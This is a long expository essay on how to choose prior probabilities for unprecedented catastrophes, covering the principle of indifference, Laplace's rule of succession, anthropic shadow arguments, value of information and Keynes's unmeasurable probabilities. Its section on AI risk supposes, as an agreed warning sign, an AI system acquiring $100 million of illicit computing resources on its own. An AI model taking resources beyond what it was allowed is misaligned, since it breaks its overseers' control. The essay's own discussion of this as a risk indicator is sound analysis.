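An official who can buy a year's protection for 20 units should therefore buy it if she puts a uniform prior on the probability of catastrophe within a decade. She should refuse if she puts that prior on the probability within a century, even though she knows the same things about the danger in both cases.

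### Two priors for the running example

The officials know more than this, since their evidence limits the probability to between 0.01% and 10%. A uniform prior over that range has its mean at the midpoint, 5.0%. The expected loss without the precaution is then 50 units, so the government should pay 20 units to avoid it.

But 10% is a thousand times as large as 0.01%, and an official might say that she doesn't even know the order of magnitude. She could then use a *log-uniform* prior, which is uniform in the logarithm of the probability and gives equal weight to each factor of ten. For a range from *a* to *b*, its density at *p* is 1/(*p* ln(*b*/*a*)). To find the mean, she multiplies this density by *p* and integrates from *a* to *b*. The two factors of *p* cancel, leaving

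E[*p*] = (*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*) = 0.0999/ln 1,000 ≈ 1.45%.

The expected loss is now 14.5 units, and the government should not pay.

| | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| Weight on 0.1% to 1% | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| Weight on 1% to 10% | 90.1% | 33.3% |
| Weight below the 2% break-even point | 20% | 77% |
| Mean probability | 5.0% | 1.45% |
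| Expected loss without the precaution | 50 | 14.5 |
| Better act | Pay | Do not pay |

Both priors claim to express ignorance of where the probability lies within the range. The uniform prior is nevertheless 90% confident that it is above 1%, which is a strong opinion for someone who claims to have no idea of its size. The log-uniform prior is 77% confident that the probability is below the break-even point, and that is an opinion too. (Estimates of how far the climate will warm face a similar choice between scales.)

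The log-uniform prior also depends heavily on the floor of the range, which is often the hardest part to justify. If the evidence supported a floor of 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the mean would rise to 2.15% and the government should pay after all. If the floor were one in a million, the mean would fall to 0.87%. The mean of the uniform prior would stay close to 5% in both cases, because it is halfway between the floor and a much larger ceiling. An official who prefers the uniform prior is relying mainly on her ceiling of 10%.

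### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

To repair the principle, Keynes proposed that it should not apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two possible but incompatible alternatives of the same form. "He comes from the British Isles" splits into "he comes from Great Britain" and "he comes from Ireland", so it cannot be paired with "he comes from France". If we define "country" so that no country contains two others, the principle works again. "This book is not red" covers black, blue and every other colour, so red and not-red are not a suitable pair either. In the card example, a mixed pair can come about in two ways and a black pair in only one, so Keynes rejected the list of numbers and accepted the list of arrangements.

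The repair removes these contradictions, but it gives no answer in the officials' cases. "No catastrophe" covers countless different futures, as "not red" covers countless colours. Ranges of values have the same problem, since every range contains smaller ranges of the same kind. Keynes allowed the principle for a point on a line of known length if we first divide the line into equal segments. That requires a unit everyone accepts as equal, and he admitted that density and volume have none. The officials have none either, because one can divide the range into percentage points and the other into factors of ten.

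Keynes also showed that using the principle requires some knowledge. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we normally treat the colours alike because we judge that colour makes no difference to which ball comes out. If the black balls were iron and the white ones tin, and we drew them with a magnet, the difference would matter a great deal. We therefore have to judge which known differences are irrelevant before applying the principle, and Keynes thought no mechanical rule could replace that judgement.

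### Jaynes and the thrown straws

Jaynes tried to do better with a geometrical puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone draws a chord at random across a circle, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? There are at least three plausible answers.

- A chord is long enough if it passes within half a radius of the centre. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
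- With one end of the chord fixed, the other end must fall on the third of the rim that lies opposite. If all points on the rim are equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- The midpoint of the chord must lie inside a circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. If all midpoints are equally likely, the probability is 1/4.

Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw thrown onto a circle on the floor. He noticed that Bertrand had not specified the circle's size or position. If the problem has a definite answer, he argued, that answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly larger or slightly to one side. This rules out two of the three methods. If the pairs of points where the straws cross the rim are evenly distributed on one circle, they will not be evenly distributed on a smaller circle inside it. If the midpoints of the chords are spread evenly over one circle, they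 will not be spread evenly over a circle slightly to the left. Only the method based on distance passes both tests, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested this by standing over a circle five inches across and throwing broom straws at it. The chord lengths from 128 successful throws closely matched Jaynes's prediction. He argued that a thrower who can barely hit the circle certainly lacks the skill to produce a different pattern on every circle nearby.

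Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* that resolving the paradox requires either separating several problems that Bertrand's wording runs together or showing that he posed a single definite problem. Jaynes took the second approach, but the experiment supports his answer only for thrown straws. If someone picks the two ends of the chord by spinning a pointer at the centre of the circle, the long-run frequency will be 1/3. Jaynes himself said that having no reason to prefer one event to another is not enough to make them equally frequent, and that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords. The symmetries he used hold for a clumsy throw at a small target. To follow his method, an official would need to know comparable facts about the process that causes the catastrophe.

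### Changing the units, and maximum entropy

One symmetry that may carry over to catastrophes is that the choice of units should not matter. Suppose one analyst measures the unknown average waiting time *t* until the catastrophe in years, and another measures it in months. If they are equally ignorant, it seems that both should use the same function as their prior, although the second analyst's numbers are twelve times as large. Only a density proportional to 1/*t*, which the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended, permits this. It gives the interval from 10 to 20 the same weight in months as in years, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the endpoints. This is the log-uniform prior again. When the yearly probability is small, it is roughly 1/*t*, so an official persuaded by the argument would arrive at a mean of about 1.45% and refuse the precaution.

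Norton replies that the two analysts are not in the same state of knowledge. Both know that one set of numbers will be twelve times the other, which is a real difference between their positions even if it seems too small to matter. The argument for 1/*t* also supplies no bounds. Without a floor and a ceiling, the total weight under 1/*t* is infinite, so the density is not a probability distribution. The choice of floor alone can change the decision in the running example.

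Jeffreys also devised a general rule for choosing priors. For the probability of a yes-or-no event in repeated trials, the rule gives a different result, a density proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Confined to the range from 0.01% to 10%, this prior has a mean of about 3.5% and an expected loss of 35 units, so the government should pay. An official who wants to follow Jeffreys must therefore decide whether to treat the danger as a waiting time or as a series of trials.

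Jaynes's other method was *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a distribution over a list of outcomes, −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, measures how spread out it is. The analyst writes down what she knows as constraints and chooses the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them, so that she assumes as little as possible beyond her evidence. For a die about which she knows nothing, this gives 1/6 to each face. If she learns that its long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six.

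The maximum-entropy method is useful when the analyst has definite information to use as constraints. Without constraints, it reproduces the principle of indifference, including its faults. Two outcomes get a probability of 1/2 each and three get 1/3 each, so the result still depends on how the outcomes are listed. For a continuous quantity, the analyst must also choose the scale on which to measure the distribution's spread. If the probability of catastrophe is known only to lie between 0.01% and 10%, measuring spread on the probability itself gives the uniform prior, while measuring it on the logarithm gives the log-uniform prior.

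### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton thinks all these repairs address the wrong problem. He thinks the principle of indifference is correct, and that the contradictions come from the further assumption that ignorance must be represented by a probability distribution.

In his strongest example, a glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. A uniform prior over the first ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, while a uniform prior over the second gives 2/3 that there is more wine. The two descriptions are identical except that "water" and "wine" are swapped, so nothing about either one could justify choosing it over the other. A log-uniform prior does treat the two liquids alike, giving each a probability of 1/2 of being the larger part, but so do countless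 other priors.

Adding more symmetries does not help, because they soon conflict. If we know only that a number *x* lies between 0 and 1, we could just as well describe it by 1 − *x*, which has the same range. If our ignorance is the same under both descriptions, *x* must be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. We could also describe it by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup>), which has the same range too and, like 1 − *x*, returns the original number when applied twice. This formula turns 0.2 into 0.4, so by the same reasoning *x* must be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. Both requirements can hold only if *x* has no chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument from other starting points eliminates other intervals, until no probability is left anywhere between 0 and 1.

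Someone who knew only that a number lay between 0 and 1 would have no grounds for calling one scale natural and another contrived. We can say that nobody would measure a length or a probability by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup>) because we know what lengths and probabilities are. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that the water and wine puzzle may leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting requirements. In his last book he dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem, a dismissal Norton considers circular.

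Norton takes complete ignorance to mean having the same degree of belief, which he labels *I*, in every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. He argues that if we are wholly ignorant about a claim, swapping it with its negation should make no difference, so we believe both to the same degree. He adds that we should never believe a claim less than another claim that implies it. Extinction implies catastrophe, so our belief in catastrophe must be at least as strong as our belief in extinction. Likewise, "no catastrophe" implies "no extinction", so our belief in "no extinction" must be at least as strong as our belief in "no catastrophe". Since we believe each claim to the same degree as its negation, our belief in extinction must also be at least as strong as our belief in catastrophe, which makes the two equal.

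No probability distribution can behave like this. If extinction and lesser disaster are mutually exclusive, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, but in Norton's state all three claims have the same value, *I*. Three equal probabilities can satisfy the sum only if each is zero, and then the claims' negations would each have a probability of 1, when they should also be zero.

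The drawback is that *I* is not a number. An official cannot multiply it by 1,000 units and compare the product with 20, so Norton's account describes her ignorance but gives her no guidance on what to do. It also doesn't describe the officials very well, because they have a range, which is already more than ignorance, and they understand what "extinction" means. Keynes observed that merely understanding a claim can be relevant evidence about it. A Bayesian could reasonably deny that anyone who understands both "extinction" and "no extinction" should believe them equally.

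### What the officials already know

Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary. He argues that people with no information about the probabilities have no reason to believe they are equal, and that assuming so is no better than assuming something very different. This is too harsh in the case of the woman with the three boxes, who could defend equal probabilities better than unequal ones. The criticism is fair in the officials' case, because they have no agreed list or scale and their decision depends on which one they choose.

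Many Bayesians would accept this and say that an official should not try to express ignorance at all. Van Elst (2018), in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, describes probability as representing what a researcher knows about a problem, and traces a theory that starts from prior information back to Laplace. On this view, the cube factory is puzzling only because the story leaves out what a visitor would notice. If she sees workers cutting the cubes from bars with an adjustable saw, she has some reason to spread her belief evenly over length. If they pour measured amounts of molten iron into moulds, volume is the better choice. Norton partly agrees, since he accepts equal probabilities for people who know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities.

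An official usually knows something about how the catastrophe could happen, and this can guide her choice of prior. If several safeguards must fail together, the probability of catastrophe is a product of several uncertain numbers, and a tenfold error in any one of them makes the result ten times too high or too low. That is a reason to think in factors of ten, as the log-uniform prior does. If any one of several separate causes would be enough, their probabilities roughly add up, and the total can be very low only if every one of them is very low, which is a reason to give less weight to the bottom of the range. In both cases she can explain her grounds for the prior to her colleague, who may know something about the safeguards that she doesn't. But she may know that three safeguards must fail without knowing how often each of them fails, and if nobody has ever tested them, she needs a prior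 for that as well.

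## What a short record without catastrophe can show

Bayesians can accept arbitrary priors because they expect evidence to shrink the differences between the resulting estimates. In the railway example, 30 of the last 1,000 trains broke down. An analyst who started with a uniform prior over the breakdown rate would now put the chance of a breakdown at 31/1,002, or 3.09%. Starting with Jeffreys's prior would give 30.5/1,001, or 3.05%, a difference too small to matter to a railway manager.

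Conditioning on evidence multiplies the odds between two rival hypotheses by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If new evidence keeps favouring the same hypothesis, and the ratio stays well away from 1, the combined ratios eventually outweigh any prior odds. Two people will then converge, provided that neither gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero and that they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. But the ratio is often very close to 1 when the evidence consists only of years without a catastrophe.

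### The rule of succession

Suppose the government can buy protection one year at a time for 20 units. The catastrophe would still cost 1,000 units, so the break-even probability is still 2%. The catastrophe has the same unknown probability *p* every year, and *n* years have passed without it.

For a given *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A convenient family of priors for this problem is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>. With *a* = *b* = 1 it is the uniform prior, and with *a* = *b* = 1/2 it is Jeffreys's prior. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> gives another Beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The mean of a Beta distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so after *n* quiet years the probability of catastrophe in the next year is

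*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

For the uniform prior this is 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession* applied to a record without events. For Jeffreys's prior it is 0.5/(*n* + 1). After 40 quiet years the uniform prior gives 1/42, or 2.4%, and Jeffreys's prior gives 0.5/41, or 1.2%. An official should buy another year's protection under the uniform prior but not under Jeffreys's.

More quiet years would end this particular disagreement. The estimated probability falls below 2% once the record is longer than 24 years under Jeffreys's prior, and longer than 48 under the uniform prior. But the uniform prior's estimate will stay about twice the other, because quiet years add nothing to *a*, which is 1 for the uniform prior and 1/2 for Jeffreys's, and both estimates are close to *a*/*n* in a long record. In the railway example, the 30 breakdowns are added to *a*, so it hardly matters whether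 *a* was 1 or 1/2.

The two priors from the running example, which restrict *p* to between 0.01% and 10%, also give different estimates even after 40 years without a catastrophe. The mean of *p* falls from 5.0% to 2.3% under the uniform prior and from 1.45% to 0.49% under the log-uniform prior.

The usual derivation of Laplace's rule lets *p* take infinitely many values. Zabell (1989), a history of the debate over the rule, calls the infinity unnecessary and begins with a finite version. An official who gives equal probability to every possible number of catastrophes in a fixed run of years, as in the flood example, again gets 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* quiet years, however long the run is.

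Laplace's rule never allows anyone to conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. After *n* quiet years, it gives *m* further quiet years a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which falls towards zero as *m* grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Haldane, a British scientist, proposed an alternative that gives a positive probability to catastrophe being impossible. Suppose an official puts half her belief on *p* = 0 and spreads the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. After *n* quiet years, her probability of catastrophe in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2)<sup>2</sup>, the square of the 1/(*n* + 2) given by Laplace's rule.

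*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% probability in the first period. It suggests starting from a lower probability based on similar events or common sense. For example, a Beta prior with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99 starts at 1%, which is equivalent to adding 98 hypothetical years without the event to a uniform prior.

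| Prior | Probability before the record begins | After 40 quiet years | Expected loss for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 2.4% | 23.8 |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 1.2% | 12.2 |
| Beta, *a* = 1 and *b* = 99 | 1% | 0.71% | 7.1 |
| Half on "never", half uniform | 25% | 0.06% | 0.6 |

Only the uniform prior justifies paying 20 units, although the range of estimates is far narrower than it was before the record began.

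A record also makes the choice of time unit matter less. With no record, Laplace's rule gives a yearly probability of 92% if the official counts in months and 50% if she counts in years. After two quiet years, the figures for the next year are 32% and 25%, and after 40, both are 2.4%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that removes the difference. After *n* quiet years, it gives the chance of an event in the next *m* years as *m*/(*n* + *m*), whatever the unit of time.

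### Whether years are comparable trials

These formulas treat every year as another draw from the same urn. De Finetti expressed this assumption as *exchangeability*, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how many catastrophes it contains and not on when they occur. An official who judges the years exchangeable must therefore give a quiet year long ago the same weight as a recent one when estimating the risk for next year.

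The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war since 1945. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1.2% for the next year, and Jeffreys's prior gives 0.6%. Both calculations assume that the yearly probability is constant, which is hard to believe about nuclear war. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, while in 1962 two heavily armed countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The number of nuclear states, the size of their arsenals and the warning systems have all changed since, so the absence of nuclear war in 1946 is very little evidence about the danger in 2027.

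An analyst could count crises instead of years. Suppose she finds five crises since 1945 that could have led to nuclear war but didn't. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/7, or 14%, that the next crisis will end in war. If crises continue to occur once every 16 years on average, the yearly probability is about 0.9%, not far from the 1.2% she would get by counting years. But in a year when a crisis is already under way, counting crises gives 14%, while counting years still gives 1.2%. The analyst also has to decide which crises were serious enough to count. If she counted ten, the probability per crisis would fall to 1/12.

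### How slowly silence discriminates

Even if all the years are comparable, a quiet record is informative only about fairly high probabilities.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 40 quiet years | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 45% | 20% |
| 1% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly probability of 10%, but they hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Such a record has a probability of 0.923 at the higher figure and 0.992 at the lower, a likelihood ratio of 1.07 to 1 in favour of the lower. An official who thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 52%. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by only about 1.0009, so it would take about 2,560 such years to reach 10 to 1.

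If the two officials' figures of 0.1% and 5% were yearly probabilities, a record without catastrophe would distinguish them better. After 46 quiet years, the likelihood ratio would reach 10 to 1 in favor of the lower figure. As a rough guide, *n* quiet years count heavily against yearly probabilities several times higher than 1/*n* and very little against those far below 1/*n*. Whether this is enough to guide a decision depends on the break-even probability. If that is 2% a year, 80 quiet years are useful evidence. If the loss is a thousand times as large and the precaution costs the same, the break-even probability falls to 0.002% a year, and the same record is almost worthless.

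### Records that only survivors can keep

A quiet record may seem to show even less if the catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named after the histories that no one could observe, and claims that a straightforward reading of the past will underestimate the chance of events that could wipe out humanity. Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument five years earlier. They wrote that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, life's survival on Earth does not by itself rule out, even at 99% confidence, that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that escaped.

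Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. On standard Bayesian views, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. Imagine a man who sleeps in a cabin with an old stove. If the stove is sound, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatally poisoning him on any night, and if it is faulty, the chance is 1 in 2. He could never observe his own death, but waking up ten mornings in a row is still about 1,000 times as likely if the stove is sound as if it is faulty, and he would be foolish to ignore that.

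Thomas accepts that there is a selection effect but argues that another effect cancels it. Suppose large asteroids strike the Earth at an unknown average rate, and each strike has a 10% chance of ending all life. On average, survivors find only 90% as many past strikes as the rate would normally produce, because histories with more strikes are less likely to leave survivors. So if we take survival for granted, a record of nine strikes suggests a rate that would normally produce ten. But survival is also evidence of a lower rate, because life is more likely to last if strikes are rare.

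The cancellation is exact in this simple model. The probability that *k* strikes occurred and life survived is the ordinary probability of *k* strikes multiplied by 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. The second factor is the same at every rate, so it cancels when we compare rates. Nine strikes that might have killed everybody therefore provide the same evidence about the rate as nine harmless ones.

A defender of the anthropic shadow would have to take her own existence as given and refuse to count it as evidence about the rate of catastrophe. A universe with enough planets will have survivors somewhere whatever the rate, which can make this refusal look reasonable. But survivors are rarer when the rate is high, and she would have to explain why that has no bearing on her being one of them. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so Thomas's argument may not persuade everyone.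 The issue matters less for the nuclear record, because a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left people able to write about it.

### Evidence other than silence

An analyst can often learn more about the probability of a catastrophe by testing how often each of the failures that would cause it occurs than by observing that the catastrophe hasn't happened. Suppose a plant will release a poisonous gas only if three safeguards fail on the same occasion. Engineers test each safeguard 1,000 times and find that each fails about 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing together is about 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million per occasion. Supporting that figure by observing the whole plant would take on the order of a million occasions without an accident, while the tests took 3,000.

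The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently. If an earthquake or a careless maintenance crew disables all three on one occasion in 10,000, the true probability is about a hundred times the calculated one. Tests on separate components would not reveal this, so the engineers also need evidence about common causes of failure.

Near misses are also useful, because they are more frequent than catastrophes. If a control room has had eight serious false alarms in 80 years, the rate is roughly one every ten years. The chance that a false alarm leads to disaster is harder to estimate. None of the eight did, and Laplace's rule would give a 1/10 chance for the next. Near misses therefore help to estimate how often false alarms occur, but the estimate of how often one leads to disaster still depends on a prior. Engineers may also disagree about whether a false alarm that operators caught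 in time shows that the system works or that it nearly failed.

Asteroid impacts are the best case, because scientists understand the mechanism and can observe it without waiting for a disaster. Geologists date old craters and measure their sizes. Astronomers track asteroids and calculate their orbits from laws of motion tested on many other objects. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause human extinction, but almost every new observation of an orbit bears on the probability of one. This evidence soon moves analysts with different priors towards similar estimates.

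### Rival theories that predict the same past

Some unprecedented dangers may lack this kind of evidence altogether. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (Blee-Goldman, 2026) calls a probability *canonical* if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical in this sense. Blee-Goldman argues that the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI is not, even for a perfect Bayesian with unlimited computing power.

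The argument treats a framework as a programming language in which a person states her theories. Theories with short descriptions get high prior probabilities, but a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. The essay illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an incoming asteroid. Theories on which AI kills everyone might be short in a language suited to Yudkowsky's concepts but long in one suited to Bostrom's.

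Data would normally correct such a bias. But if theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety fit AI's history to date equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so the data barely change the prior odds. Blee-Goldman calls this *evidential screening*.

The choice of language can have a very large effect on the estimate. Suppose one group of theories puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% and another puts it at 1%. In one language the high-risk theories are ten bits shorter, which gives them prior odds of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, to 1. In another language the low-risk theories have the same advantage. If the evidence is equally likely under both groups (a likelihood ratio of 1), averaging over all the theories gives 49.95% in the first language and 1.05% in the second. Averaging barely narrows the gap because each language puts nearly all the weight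 on one group.

The essay's appendix proves a general version of this result, but only for cases in which screening holds and the two languages favour opposite groups by a wide margin. It does not prove that AI is such a case. The appendix only defines screening, although the main text claims that it "proves" that data cannot override the priors. Nobody has measured how long the rival theories are in any language, and the essay introduces its examples with "perhaps". The essay also uses a known theorem to show that the disagreement cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the instructions for translating one language into the other. A high limit makes a large disagreement possible but does not guarantee one.

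The screening assumption also excludes many ordinary theories. Blee-Goldman writes that a thousand years of safe AI would never wash out the priors. But if a theory puts the probability of disaster at 1% a year, the chance of a thousand years without one is about 1 in 23,000, so such a record would all but refute the theory. Screening fits theories in which the danger begins only after AI passes some threshold it has not yet reached. Such theories exist, and no number of safe years before the threshold counts against them.

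People can also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Suppose a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it and raises her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Another expects the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI and lowers his. Blee-Goldman models the gap between two such people's estimates as a random walk, which narrows with some observations and widens with others. If all steps are the same size and 40% of them widen the gap, agreement takes on average five times as long as if none did. At 49% it takes fifty times as long, and above 50% the gap tends to grow. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage for any real dispute is unknown.

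The essay's last argument concerns a common definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Whether a loss is permanent depends on the whole endless future. Blee-Goldman proves, under stated assumptions about the set of such futures, that any computer program that must give a verdict in finite time will misclassify some of them. Reducing the errors requires extra information that no computation can supply. Blee-Goldman conjectures that two frameworks would therefore choose different definitions, and asks readers to help prove or refute this. An official can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether AI will kill a billion people before 2100.

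A commenter on the essay objected that novelty does not make a probability unknowable. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The commenter thought that AI was similar, because people argue about it using claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and the everyday world contains plenty of evidence about all three. In the commenter's view, a patient enough ideal reasoner could settle the matter from what is already known.

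Blee-Goldman agreed about the meteor because everyone accepts the mechanism, but replied that a large amount of data doesn't help unless it discriminates between the theories. If both predict exactly the same present, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. That is correct, but the commenter was questioning whether they do predict the same present. Blee-Goldman conceded that frameworks predict some details with different accuracy, but maintained that a theory's supporters can replace a faulty component and keep its conclusion about catastrophe. Whether they can do so without making the theory less plausible has to be decided case by case.

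The essay's proposal does not depend on who is right about this. The rival camps would look for an event that both expect to come before the catastrophe and agree in advance on how observing it would change their estimates. For AI, Blee-Goldman suggests a system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. For a new pandemic, the event could be sustained transmission between humans. Agreeing only that the event must precede the catastrophe would not be enough, since the two sides could still draw opposite conclusions when it happened.

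### What it would be worth to know

Gathering evidence takes money and time, and the running example shows how much it could be worth. In the original choice, the government decides once whether to pay 20 units, and the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 10%. The *value of information* is the amount by which learning the exact probability before deciding would lower the expected loss.

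An official with the uniform prior who learns nothing more will pay the 20 units. The information can help her only if the probability turns out to be below 2%, which she considers 20% likely. She then keeps the 20 units and accepts an expected loss that averages about 10, for a net gain of about 10. The information is therefore worth about 0.2 × 10, or 2.0 units.

With the log-uniform prior, she would not pay for the precaution without the information. The information therefore helps only if the probability is above 2%, which she considers 23% likely. In those cases, her expected loss without the precaution would average about 50 units, so paying 20 saves her about 30. The information is worth about 0.23 × 30, or 6.9 units.

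These are the most she should spend on research, since no real study would reveal the probability exactly. A study that showed only whether the probability was above or below 2% would be worth just as much as one that revealed it exactly. An official who is already certain that the probability is 0.1%, or that it is 5%, would pay nothing for either study. People with the strongest opinions therefore see the least reason to fund research that might correct them.

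The calculation assumes that no catastrophe occurs during the study. Suppose instead that a free study takes the first tenth of the period of danger, the risk is spread evenly over the period, and the precaution still costs 20 units afterwards. With the uniform prior, going unprotected during the study adds about 5 units of expected loss. This brings the total for waiting to about 22.8 units, compared with 20 for paying at once, so the official should not wait. With the log-uniform prior, waiting has an expected loss of about 8.7 units, compared with 14.5 for never paying, so she should wait.

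If the government can buy the precaution now and cancel it later for a refund, it can have protection while the study runs. Waiting is more dangerous when the precaution has to be in place early, as with a dam that takes ten years to build, or when the danger grows in the meantime. It is most dangerous when the only evidence anyone expects is more years without a catastrophe. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is 5%, a government that waits 40 years for a reassuring record has an 87% chance of suffering a catastrophe in that time.

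## Keynes and Knight on probabilities that cannot be calculated

Every calculation so far has started from a prior, which assumes that an official can always put a number on the danger. In 1921 Keynes and Knight each published a book that rejected this assumption. Keynes argued that we cannot always measure numerically how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Knight argued that some events are too unlike other events for anyone to measure how often they happen.

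### Probability as a logical relation

Keynes wanted probability to guide decisions. The economist Baccini (2004) argues that Keynes wrote *A Treatise on Probability* in opposition to the logician John Venn, whose frequency theory gave probability no role in deciding what to do.

In the *Treatise*, Keynes developed the logical reading of probability, on which a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, with proof and disproof as the extreme cases. If a bag holds three white balls and one black, and a woman draws one without looking, her evidence supports "the ball is white" to degree 3/4, however lucky she feels.

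For Keynes, a conclusion is probable only relative to some body of evidence, just as a town is far away only relative to some other place. If the woman learns that the black ball was lying on top, the probability changes, but the earlier figure still correctly describes how far her earlier evidence supported the conclusion.

### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes derived numerical probabilities from the principle of indifference, which he restricted to alternatives that cannot be divided into smaller ones of the same kind. Without such alternatives, a probability may have no numerical value. The philosopher Broad (1922), reviewing Keynes's book, noted that they occur in games of chance and in textbook problems about bags of balls, but not in many other cases.

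One of Keynes's examples was the *Waratah*, a steamship that disappeared off South Africa in 1909. Underwriters quoted a daily price for reinsuring her. The price rose as time passed, fell when ships left to search for her, and rose again when someone found unidentified wreckage. It fell once more when people remembered that another ship had drifted for two months and survived. Keynes asked whether anyone could seriously claim that the resulting figures, such as 75%, 83% and 78%, were rationally determined.

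Each piece of news clearly raised or lowered the probability that the ship had sunk. The wreckage raised it, but nothing showed by how much. The underwriters could still trade, because an underwriter needs only a premium that exceeds the risk, not an exact figure for it.

Keynes thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a general law. One set contains the most experiments, another varies the conditions most carefully, and the third concerns a law of wider scope. He saw no way to say which law is the most probable, and he did not think they were equally probable either. He compared this with the similarity between books. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than like one in blue calf. But there may be no answer to whether it is more like the blue morocco book or one in red calf, because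 the first differs from it in colour and the second in leather.

Keynes thought the same could happen with the weather. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor as likely as not. He thought the decision whether to take an umbrella was then arbitrary, and that it was rational to follow a whim and waste no time debating it.

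That advice makes sense only if the decision depends on whether rain is more likely than not. In the umbrella example at the start, carrying an umbrella meant a loss of 1 unit and a soaking meant a loss of 10, so the break-even probability was 10%. A walker who sees black clouds may be sure that the chance of rain is above 10% even if they cannot compare it with 50%. This is possible in Keynes's theory because a probability with no number of its own can be greater or smaller than one that has a number.

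### The weight of evidence

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the amount of relevant evidence behind it, which he called the *weight* of the evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. If we know that an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the probability of drawing a white one is 1/2. If we don't know the proportions and have no reason to favour either colour, Keynes would still put the probability at 1/2, but with less weight behind it.

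Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn, putting each one back, and all ten are white. If she knows that half the balls in the urn are white, the chance that the next one is white is still 1/2. If she began with a uniform prior over the proportion of white balls, Laplace's rule now gives 11/12. Weight therefore matters when she is deciding whether to look for more evidence, because further draws could change her estimate only for the urn whose proportion she doesn't know.

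It is less clear whether weight should matter once the looking has stopped. Suppose an official puts two dangers at 2.5% each, one because of a long record and the other because of a hunch. If the losses are equal, a Bayesian making a single choice treats the two alike. Keynes suspected that this left something out, but he found the question highly perplexing. As an illustration, he wrote down a coefficient that marks down a prospect when it is risky or when its weight is low:

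*c* = 2*pw*/((1 + *q*)(1 + *w*)).

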